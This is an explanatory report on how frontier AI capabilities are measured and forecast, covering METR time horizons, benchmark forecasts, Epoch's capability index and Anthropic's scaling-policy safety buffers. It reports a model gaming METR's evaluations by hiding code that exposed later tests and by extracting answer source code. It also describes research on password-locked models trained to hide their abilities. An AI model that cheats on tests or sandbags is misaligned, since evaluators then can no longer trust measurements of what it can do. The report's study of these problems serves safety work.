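Better results on the easiest tasks can, strangely, lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there strongly affect the fit and flatten the curve. A flatter curve also declines more slowly on long tasks, where there are few data points to constrain it, so it crosses 50% later. Without those failures, the curve is steeper. The 80% horizon, which is a better guide to reliable performance,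 almost doubled to over two hours.

Other reasonable changes to the analysis also mostly lowered the 50% horizon:

| Change | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Fitting other plausible curves | down by up to 35% |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | down by 40%, to about 7 hours |
| Treating tasks longer than 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | down by roughly 10–15% |
| Adjusting for noise in the human times | down by perhaps 25–40% |

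The last adjustment is the least certain. METR estimated that the time one person takes on a task falls within a factor of three of the task's true length in 80% of cases, and a researcher's estimate within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest probably include many with overestimated lengths, which inflates the horizons of models that can solve them. None of the changes moved Opus 4.6's horizon outside its original interval, mostly because the interval was so wide. METR still considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

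In May, METR added Mythos Preview to its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing task suite. The measurement for Mythos Preview is therefore best treated as a lower bound. A developer with a capability threshold of 190 hours and an alert at 19 hours could not have used the suite to determine whether a model had reached the alert level.

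Cheating made the next time horizon even harder to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated attempts to cheat. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the tests it would later have to pass. In another it extracted source code describing the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. A tester can learn little from such an attempt about whether the model could have done the task honestly, so counting it as either a success or a failure is not quite right.

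METR's record also had gaps. Each measurement takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't test every model, so someone who waited for the next measurement could miss a model altogether. Several important releases of spring 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still had no published horizon that summer.

The November 2026 measurements use a broader set of tasks, some far longer than those in the old suite and some more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The new tasks have extended the scale, but the exponential trend applies to work that a program can check, and progress on work that needs judgment is much harder to measure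 in hours.

### Is the trend an artifact?

The level of a horizon depends heavily on the analysis, so the trend might too. Some reasons to doubt the trend hold up better than others.

Developers could train on the tasks that are publicly available, about 15% of the suite. When METR left those tasks out, most models' 50% horizons moved by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of machine-learning research problems, including one that Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 solved every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimization problems elsewhere. METR's explanation is that a few tasks can move a horizon a long way by chance. This is plausible, but a shift of that size still matters for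 forecasting, because it equals about three months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

A more fundamental objection is to METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaced that assumption with a flexible curve, fitted to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. On the fitted curve, difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, while elsewhere the relation is close to METR's. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

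This could explain some of the apparent acceleration. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and the leading models crossed the easy stretch over the following year or two. But it can't explain the growth after that, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that stretch at 60 minutes. Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, which implies a doubling time of about 3.7 months on the part of the scale where METR's assumption works reasonably well.

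Errors in the human times seem to have little effect on the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed more, rising by 28–47% when the calculation accounted for failed human attempts. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. If METR's stronger contractors tended to take on the harder tasks, which remains untested, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and this would bias the trend.

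The break between the two versions of the suite is a bigger problem. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared the old and new horizons of seven systems that METR had measured on both versions, and found a slope of 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. The slope would be 1 if the new suite had changed every horizon by the same factor. With a slope of 1.21, a model whose horizon was twice as long as another's on the old suite has one about 2.3 times as long on the new. Combining old and new measurements without converting them will therefore misstate the growth rate. METR replies that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, that this comes with updating a suite without rigid selection rules, and that the better suite is worth the change. That is a fair defense of the revision, but it doesn't give forecasters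 a way to convert one scale into the other. Costa calculates that detecting a slope only 10% away from 1 would take about 31 systems measured on both versions.

Costa also looked beyond METR's suite to examine whether the public record, as of 12 August 2026, can support dated forecasts of AI progress at all. Of the 62 systems selected, only seven have both an estimate of training computation and a METR horizon, so any forecast of horizons from computation instead of date would have to rely on those seven. The gaps are not random, since developers of closed models often keep their training computation secret, and none of the 35 open-weight systems (those whose parameters anyone can download) had a horizon on the current suite.

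The same measurement program also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record. These results share tasks, scoring rules and a fitting method, so 52 points near a line are much weaker evidence than 52 independent experiments would be. The GPT-5 readings support Costa's conclusion that a forecast date is always a claim about a particular version of a particular test, though Costa does not conclude that forecasting is impossible.

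### What a horizon implies about a danger threshold

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take 16 hours for a person with the right skills but little knowledge of the project, such as a new hire. It is not the length of time a model can work alone. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A threshold defined by what an experienced insider can do in a week is therefore further away than a one-week horizon suggests.

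Real work is also messier than the test tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features that make work harder to specify or check, such as a changing environment or limited resources. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points. Models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, which supports using the trend, but the hardest real projects lie outside the tested range.

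Horizons also differ between fields. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A general software horizon can't be used to measure the ability to attack computer networks, for which researchers have measured separate horizons, and it is even less informative about laboratory work with pathogens.

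A 50% success rate may be enough for an attacker who loses little by failing and can try again, but an operation that allows only one attempt needs a rate closer to 80% or higher. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was 12 hours, ten times its 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Retrying also helps less than it would if every task had a 50% chance of success. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore raise its share of solved tasks only from about half to about two thirds.

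Very long horizons may not be very meaningful. Cotra points out that people usually split a year-long software project into pieces that take days or weeks. If AI agents can do the same, with some of them managing the others, models that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a project cleanly is itself a long and difficult task. But a developer that had set its threshold at a year of human work could find that its models had crossed it while their measured horizon was still a few weeks.

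The measure is still useful as an alert. A rising horizon shows that general ability at long technical tasks is growing and roughly how fast, which is enough to decide when to run more specific tests. But it doesn't show how long the horizon must be before a model is dangerous. Kwa and colleagues picked one month partly because it intuitively seemed dangerous, and someone else could reasonably pick two weeks or a year. If a developer's estimate of the dangerous horizon could be ten times too high, the danger could arrive 3.3 doublings early, or about 12 months at the current pace. The developer would need its safeguards ready that far ahead of the date the trend gives.

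## Forecasting benchmark scores: a backtest and its later outcome

Most AI benchmarks report the share of tasks a model solves instead of a time horizon. A developer that sets an alert at some benchmark score wants to know when models will reach it. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six forecasting methods on past data, then used one to predict scores about a year ahead. Such forecasts are rarely checked afterwards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

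The predictions concern three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix reported bugs in real software projects, and Cybench consists of cybersecurity challenges. RE-Bench covers machine-learning research engineering, and a score of 1 on it matches METR's human experts.

### One step or two

The one-step methods predict the score directly from x, which is either a model's release date or the logarithm of its training computation:

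score = σ(a·x + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u)

The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The two-step methods first predict a general measure of capability, z, and then convert it into a score:

z = c·x + d

score = σ(e·z + f)

Pimpale and colleagues tried two such measures. One, PC-1, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the variation between models. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers.

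Substituting the first equation into the second gives σ(e·c·x + e·d + f), which is again a sigmoid in x. The extra step therefore changes only which data determine the curve's position and steepness, not its shape. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model (or every model with less computation). They fitted the sigmoid to all models, assuming that the relationship between capability and score is the same for weak and strong models.

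### The backtest

The backtest used 38 models with scores on six older benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for frontier models, in percentage points.

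| Intermediate measure | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date did best here, although it was the worst predictor of scores across all 38 models. Companies release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so release date is a poor predictor of an arbitrary model's score but a fairly good predictor of the frontier.

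Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method, which predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date and then its benchmark score from that rating. Nearly all leading models have an Elo rating, but their developers rarely disclose training computation any more, and many of the models lack some of the benchmark results that PC-1 requires.

The backtest's error of 9.5 points gave little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead, as Pimpale and colleagues acknowledged. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, and each contained few frontier models.

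### The forecasts for January 2026

They made separate forecasts for ordinary and strong elicitation. For ordinary elicitation, they ran 17 models in a simple setup with two command-line tools, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. For strong elicitation, they added the best results on public leaderboards. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple setup and 62% with the best public one.

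| Benchmark | Elicitation | Forecast | Best published result by then | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Ordinary | 54% | about 74% | too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | Strong | 87% | about 82% | slightly too high |
| Cybench | Ordinary | 55% | roughly 80% | too low |
| Cybench | Strong | 66% | roughly 80% | too low |
| RE-Bench | Ordinary | 0.73 | no comparable average | undecided |

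On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic had reported 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could make several attempts and select one. The 74% comes from the benchmark's own leaderboard for models given only a command line, where Opus 4.5 led. That setup is at least as plain as the one in the forecast, though not identical. Anthropic's Cybench result for Opus 4.5 also came from a fairly plain setup, so it appears in both rows. The RE-Bench forecast can't be clearly judged because METR had added the benchmark's tasks to its time-horizon suite, where each attempt counts as a success or a failure, and a time horizon can't be converted back into an average RE-Bench score.

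The forecasters had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because their method did not account for models trained to reason at length before answering. This seems to explain much of the error for ordinary elicitation. Reasoning models can do some of what used to require an elaborate setup, so the gap between ordinary and elaborate setups on SWE-bench Verified shrank from 29 points to about 8, whereas the forecast was that it would grow to 33.

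Forecast errors are more useful to a developer when measured in time than in percentage points. The strong-elicitation curve for SWE-bench Verified reached 82% two or three months before January 2026, so the software forecast was early. The Cybench curve did not reach 80% until about June, so the cybersecurity forecast was about five months late. The late forecast is more worrying because a developer relying on it would have had less time than planned.

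Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when strongly elicited models would reach 90%. Their central estimate for SWE-bench Verified was March 2026, and Anthropic reported about 94% for Claude Mythos Preview that April. Their central estimate for Cybench was December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved nearly all the Cybench tasks, though with 30 attempts at each. For RE-Bench, the interval for matching the experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to plan around.

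With ordinary elicitation, the forecast date for reaching 90% on SWE-bench Verified was January 2028, nearly two years later than with strong elicitation. A developer that extrapolated only from its own quick tests would have expected far more time than it had.

### Why scores flatten at both ends

A sigmoid is steep in the middle and nearly flat near 0% and 100%, so a score near either end is a poor measure of ability. *Methodology*, which describes the capability index built by the research group Epoch AI, compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 13 index points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Leading models have lately gained about 14 points a year, so they would cross that range in under a year on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML.

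The sigmoid also shows how much a small error matters. If a benchmark has slope α, the score p changes with capability C at the rate:

dp/dC = α·p·(1 − p)

ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21. At a score of 50%, an error of one percentage point corresponds to about 0.2 index points, or five days of progress. At 2% or 98%, the same error corresponds to about 2.4 index points, or two months.

On real benchmarks, faulty questions can keep the best possible score below 100%, and guessing on a four-option test yields 25%. If a forecaster assumes the wrong ceiling or floor, the fitted curve will be wrong where the data are least informative.

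When benchmark scores rise steeply, little time passes between the first sign of success and near-mastery. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in early 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that June, scored 88%. Someone who waited for a clear upward trend in that score would have had at most a few months' warning.

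### Linking benchmarks on one scale

When one benchmark is nearly flat, another is usually still in its steep range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this to place models and benchmarks on a common scale. They modeled each score as:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Psychologists use similar formulas to compare students who sat different exams. Two models never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

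Ho and colleagues estimated all the values together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The formula depends only on the difference between C and D, so adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. So does doubling them all and halving the slopes. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of one easy benchmark to 0 and its slope to 1. They used no release dates in the fit, yet the capability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line over time, by 0.55 units a year, which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

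A straight-line trend is easier to extrapolate than a sigmoid, but its slope can still change. Ho and colleagues chose September 2024 as a hard test case and found that a forecast made then would have been slightly too low for the following year, because reasoning models arrived at that time.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether the scale could reveal a sudden acceleration. In simulated data, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. If the chance of a real acceleration were one in five and the method never missed one, only about 40% of alarms would be correct. They reasonably suggest treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. In the real data, they found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in spring 2024, just short of the doubling they had set as the criterion.

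The method works less well on new benchmarks. Few models do well on them at first, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think this makes the benchmarks look harder than they are. A developer whose threshold corresponded to a good score on such a benchmark would overestimate the distance to that threshold.

### The index's trend and the scores of November 2026

Epoch AI applies the same approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results arrive. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model is included only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. The current version estimates a range of plausible values for each model.

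In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that had set a record on release since September 2024. The line rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier non-reasoning models. In a previous analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated a rise of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. The two estimates of the newer pace are therefore similar, but the date of the change is less certain.

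The September fit included no models released after June, so its projection for the autumn was a real forecast. It projected a score of 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174. On 11 November, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a score of 174 for the new Claude Fable 5.2, at the top of the interval. The trend would not have reached 174 until about April 2027, so the model was roughly five months ahead of the trend. A week later, Epoch AI reported about the same score for GPT-6.2 Astra.

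Changes to the scale may explain part of the surprise. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Fable 5.1 stood at 166 by 23 October, and the November newsletter listed GPT-6 Astra at 169. Epoch AI probably raised both scores when it refitted the index to new results. If other recent models gained two or three points in the same way, Fable 5.2 was only three or four points above the September line, or about three months early. As with METR's revised task suite, a forecast and its outcome are comparable only if both use the same version of the scale.

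A single overall score also hides differences between fields. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, a gap of about five months at the current pace. For a threshold in cybersecurity or biology, the overall index can at best indicate that closer testing is needed. A record score does not guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

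### All-or-nothing scoring

Pooling can't recover progress that no benchmark records. The ten-step task described earlier, with credit only for a perfect result, is an example. For n steps that each succeed with probability p:

score = pⁿ

This assumes that the steps are independent and that the model can't go back to correct a mistake. With ten steps, halving the error rate again and again has very uneven effects on the score:

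| Success per step | Score on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 97.5% | 78% |

On a test with 50 such tasks, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time would usually solve none, and so would a much weaker model. From two scores of zero, the developer couldn't tell that the first model would solve most of the tasks if its error rate per step were halved three times. Partial credit would show the difference, but it can make a model look closer to solving the tasks than it is if the last step is much harder than the rest.

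In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such scoring can make abilities look sudden, based on several tests of reported "emergent abilities". GPT-3 models seemed to acquire multi-digit arithmetic abruptly as they got larger when only a completely correct answer counted. When the researchers instead measured how many symbols of the answer were wrong, the same models improved smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the model ranked the right option first. The researchers also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh metric.

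Jason Wei, who had led the best-known work on emergent abilities, replied that the exact answer is often what matters. Someone who asks for a sum has little use for an answer with most of the digits right. This is a fair point about usefulness, and about danger too, since an attack that fails at the last step may do no harm. But it doesn't rebut the claim that a smoother metric could have given earlier warning.

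A 2024 study by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues is a more direct challenge. They compared models by their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On some tasks, performance stayed no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved, even under continuous metrics. Partial credit would have given no early warning on those tasks. The answer to the dispute therefore seems to depend on the task, and a developer can't assume that a continuous metric would show gradual improvement before every jump.

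### Predicting abilities from smaller models

Some later work uses finer measurements to forecast. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a subset of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate, which still changes visibly when the rate is close to zero. Shengding Hu and colleagues obtained similar resolution by letting small models try each problem until they succeeded, which makes it possible to measure a success rate as low as one in 10,000. Their prediction for a larger model's score on a set of programming problems was off by 0.05%. However, that model was still small, with 2.4 billion parameters, and the method needs a fast and reliable way to check every attempt.

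In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues tried another approach. They fine-tuned small models on the task of interest, which made the ability appear at a lower level of general capability than it otherwise would. The more data they used, the lower that level was. They used this pattern to estimate the level at which the ability would emerge without fine-tuning. In some cases they could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation as those they had studied.

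How much warning a factor of four gives depends on how fast training runs grow. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation in large runs doubles about every nine months, so a fourfold increase would take about 18 months. Epoch AI has estimated growth of four to five times a year for leading models, so it would take 12 months or less. Either would be enough for the six-month installation in the earlier example, provided that the increase in ability comes from larger training runs. But much of the improvement in the reasoning models that upset the forecasts of 2024 and 2025 came from a new kind of training.

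## Anthropic's compute buffer of 2023 to 2024 and the size of the elicitation gap

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used training computation to set the size of a safety margin. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards (Anthropic, 2023). Its models were then at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as with biological weapons, or showed early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. A model would also count as level 3 if someone could bring out such an ability for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train.

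### How the sixfold buffer worked

Anthropic measured the distance to level 3 in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods. An algorithm that gets the same result with a third of the computation triples a model's effective compute. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from general measures of ability, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

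The policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic aimed to set the warning tests so that a model would trigger them at one sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, and the warning tests should trigger at 100, a sixth of that level. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, finds nothing, and tests again after a fourfold increase, at 396. Training can continue while staff assess the results, as long as effective compute grows by no more than half, to 594. Anthropic must then have the level 3 security measures in place or pause training.

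Anthropic's promise to pause training kept the buffer small, because the buffer didn't have to cover the time it takes to install safeguards, as a margin normally does. The only reason Anthropic gave for choosing six was that the buffer had to be larger than four so that training could continue during the tests. It cited no measurement of how much ability testers tend to miss.

Anthropic created the buffer by setting low thresholds on its tests. Its autonomy test listed five example tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, such as writing a program that spreads to unprotected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks triggered the alarm. Anthropic reasoned that someone could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time.

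These pass marks are lenient, but they don't guarantee an alarm. A model with a true success rate of 10% on a task has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. If it had that rate on all five tasks, it would pass three or more of them, and so trigger the alarm, about 77% of the time. At a 20% success rate, the figure would be 99%. The policy doesn't connect any of these rates to a factor of six in effective compute.

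The first full test was of Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* reports that the model failed at least three of the five autonomy tasks, although it passed a simplified version of one. It did worse than the older Claude 2.1 on some experimental tests of biological design, which Anthropic took as a sign that testers had not brought out the new model's full ability. The company wrote that its test thresholds included extra margin for this problem, but did not say how much. It was therefore relying on the buffer to cover incomplete elicitation as well as growth between tests. A reader commenting on *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* guessed that the warning tests were meant to be at least sixfold below the real threshold.

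### What a factor of six could absorb

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the text, contains a rough estimate of how fast the leading models had been advancing. Between 2018 and early 2024, effective compute grew about 35-fold a year:

4.2 (more computation) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after the main training) ≈ 35

The factor of 3 is an informal estimate. At this pace a fourfold rise takes nearly five months and a sixfold rise six months, so the quarterly test would usually have come first. Effective compute would have grown 2.4-fold in those three months, leaving a factor of 2.5 for everything else. But effective compute can grow much faster than the yearly average during a single large training run. The fourfold rule covered that case, and it left a factor of only 1.5.

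If assessment takes a month, average growth in that month uses up a factor of about 1.35 of the buffer. That leaves a factor of 1.1, or a little over a month of post-training improvement at Anthropic's own rate of threefold a year. The buffer was therefore about the right size for the testing schedule, but it left almost no room for abilities that the tests had missed.

A pause wouldn't have helped with those, because customers and anyone who has stolen the model can keep finding better ways to use it after the developer stops training.

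### From a number to an argument

Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure after 13 months, in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). It kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the three-month interval to six months, explaining that quarterly testing had forced its teams to run tests instead of improving them. Anthropic still hoped to specify a buffer some day, but judged that the science of evaluation was not yet mature enough to determine its size.

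Both reasons are plausible, but a longer interval needs a wider margin. At 35-fold growth a year, six months would have brought a 5.9-fold increase, using up nearly all of the old buffer before assessment began. If a training run had taken the full fourfold rise in that time, with post-training improvements on top, the total increase would have been 6.9-fold.

Anthropic replaced the number with a requirement to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Version 2.2 required a full assessment when a model had gained fourfold in effective compute on relevant tests, or when six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. Anthropic then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques. The case had to cover the most likely routes to harm, the test results, and how hard testers had tried to bring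 out the ability with the resources a realistic attacker would have. It also had to include an informal forecast of how much the results would improve before the next round of testing.

The new rule still left what Anthropic called headroom, in case someone modified or stole a model in the months after testing. But the company wrote that these future effects were very difficult to estimate. If a model was just below a threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step.

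Version 2.2 was stricter than the buffer in one respect. Under version 1.0, Anthropic could continue unless a test gave a warning, whereas version 2.2 required it to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it couldn't show that the model was "sufficiently far" away. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the level 3 safeguards described in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The weakness was that "sufficiently far" had no numerical definition, and the chief executive and the responsible official decided whether a model met it.

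Version 3.0 replaced the scheme in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than expected. In biology, its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available before such studies finished. In terms of the margin formula, assessment now took longer than the interval between models.

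Anthropic's other reasons had little to do with measurement. It thought one company alone could not achieve the safeguards needed at higher levels, and that pausing while competitors continued might leave the world less safe. It also found governments less interested in safety than it had hoped.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still lists capability thresholds, but says that Anthropic can't specify in detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has passed them. Instead, the company publishes a report every three to six months with its reasoning on whether the risks are acceptable. Anthropic has kept revising the policy. Version 3.4, which includes a threshold for AI research, took effect in July 2026.

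Developers still need a safety margin when a threshold's location is ambiguous, though the ambiguity is a good reason to drop a precise buffer. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range, a cautious developer can act at the near end, which is where Rockström and colleagues set the planetary boundaries. Anthropic took a precautionary step of this kind in 2025. The step protected only Anthropic's models and, as Anthropic says, the company's uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking others to follow.

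### How large the elicitation gap is

Three months after the first policy appeared, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much post-training techniques add to a model's ability. They expressed each gain in the same unit as Anthropic's buffer. If a technique raises a model's score as much as training with five times the computation would have, its compute-equivalent gain is 5:

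compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the training compute that a model without the technique would need to match the improved score. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running their own experiments. They looked for cases where a small model with a technique outperformed a larger one without it, which gives a lower bound on the gain, C′/C. The gain was more than 5 for most of the techniques and more than 20 for some.

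| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Better selection among many candidate programs | about 6 in coding | less than doubled |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | more than 9 on many tests | 10 times as much |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | more than 10 in coding | about 80 times as much |
| Fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator | more than 20 in facts, mathematics and dates | unchanged |
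| Submitting the best of 100 answers, as rated by a second model | more than 26 in mathematics | 200 times as much |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | more than 3,900 in following instructions, none on many other tests | unchanged |

The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and much of this would therefore have fallen under the 1% clause in Anthropic's definition of level 3. Answers could become much more expensive, but that matters little to an attacker who needs only a few good ones.

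The highest figures are the least reliable. When extra training computation barely improves a score, almost any technique appears to be worth an enormous amount of computation. In one case the calculation gave a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues called some of these estimates implausibly high. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their technique does best. Davidson and colleagues found a much lower gain from step-by-step prompting when they used data from a different family of models. They had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative as a whole.

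Anthropic's policy told testers to use the best techniques they knew, so the buffer only had to cover techniques that someone found later or that the testers had applied badly. The table also shows something different from this, but one comparison comes closer. In 2021, researchers trained a model to judge whether answers to mathematics problems were correct, and in 2023 others improved the method by having people check each step of the reasoning. This added a further factor of about 8. Spread over two years, that is close to Anthropic's informal estimate of threefold a year, though it is only one example.

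Some gains arrive much faster. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in software. Google researchers then built a new scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, for the same task. With it, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The two results appeared about two months apart. A developer that had set an alert at 50% would have gone from far below it to well above it without further training.

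*Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR similarly found in 2024 that, on certain tasks for AI agents, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between versions of a model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), which compares three scaffolds on five recent models, notes that this also affects forecasts, because if each developer reports results with its own best scaffold, a trend in the scores combines progress in models with progress in scaffolds.

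The gap may be narrowing for simple setups, as it did on SWE-bench Verified when reasoning models arrived. But this evidence comes from one popular benchmark that developers have optimized for years, and it doesn't show that testers find most of a model's ability in biology or cyberattacks.

A buffer for Anthropic's fourfold interval and a month of assessment can be worked out for different gains after the test:

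buffer = 4 × 1.35 × gain found after the test

| Gain found after the test | Buffer needed | How early the alarm comes at 35-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4-fold | about 6 months |
| 3-fold (a year at Anthropic's estimate) | 16-fold | about 9 months |
| 5-fold | 27-fold | about 11 months |
| 20-fold | 108-fold | about 16 months |

A 20-fold gain would have required a buffer 18 times as large as Anthropic's. Effective compute was growing so fast, however, that this larger buffer would have raised the alarm only ten months earlier.

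### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

Testers rarely know how much of a model's ability they have missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding a known amount of ability. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when a prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, using the model's score with the password as the measure of how much there was to recover.

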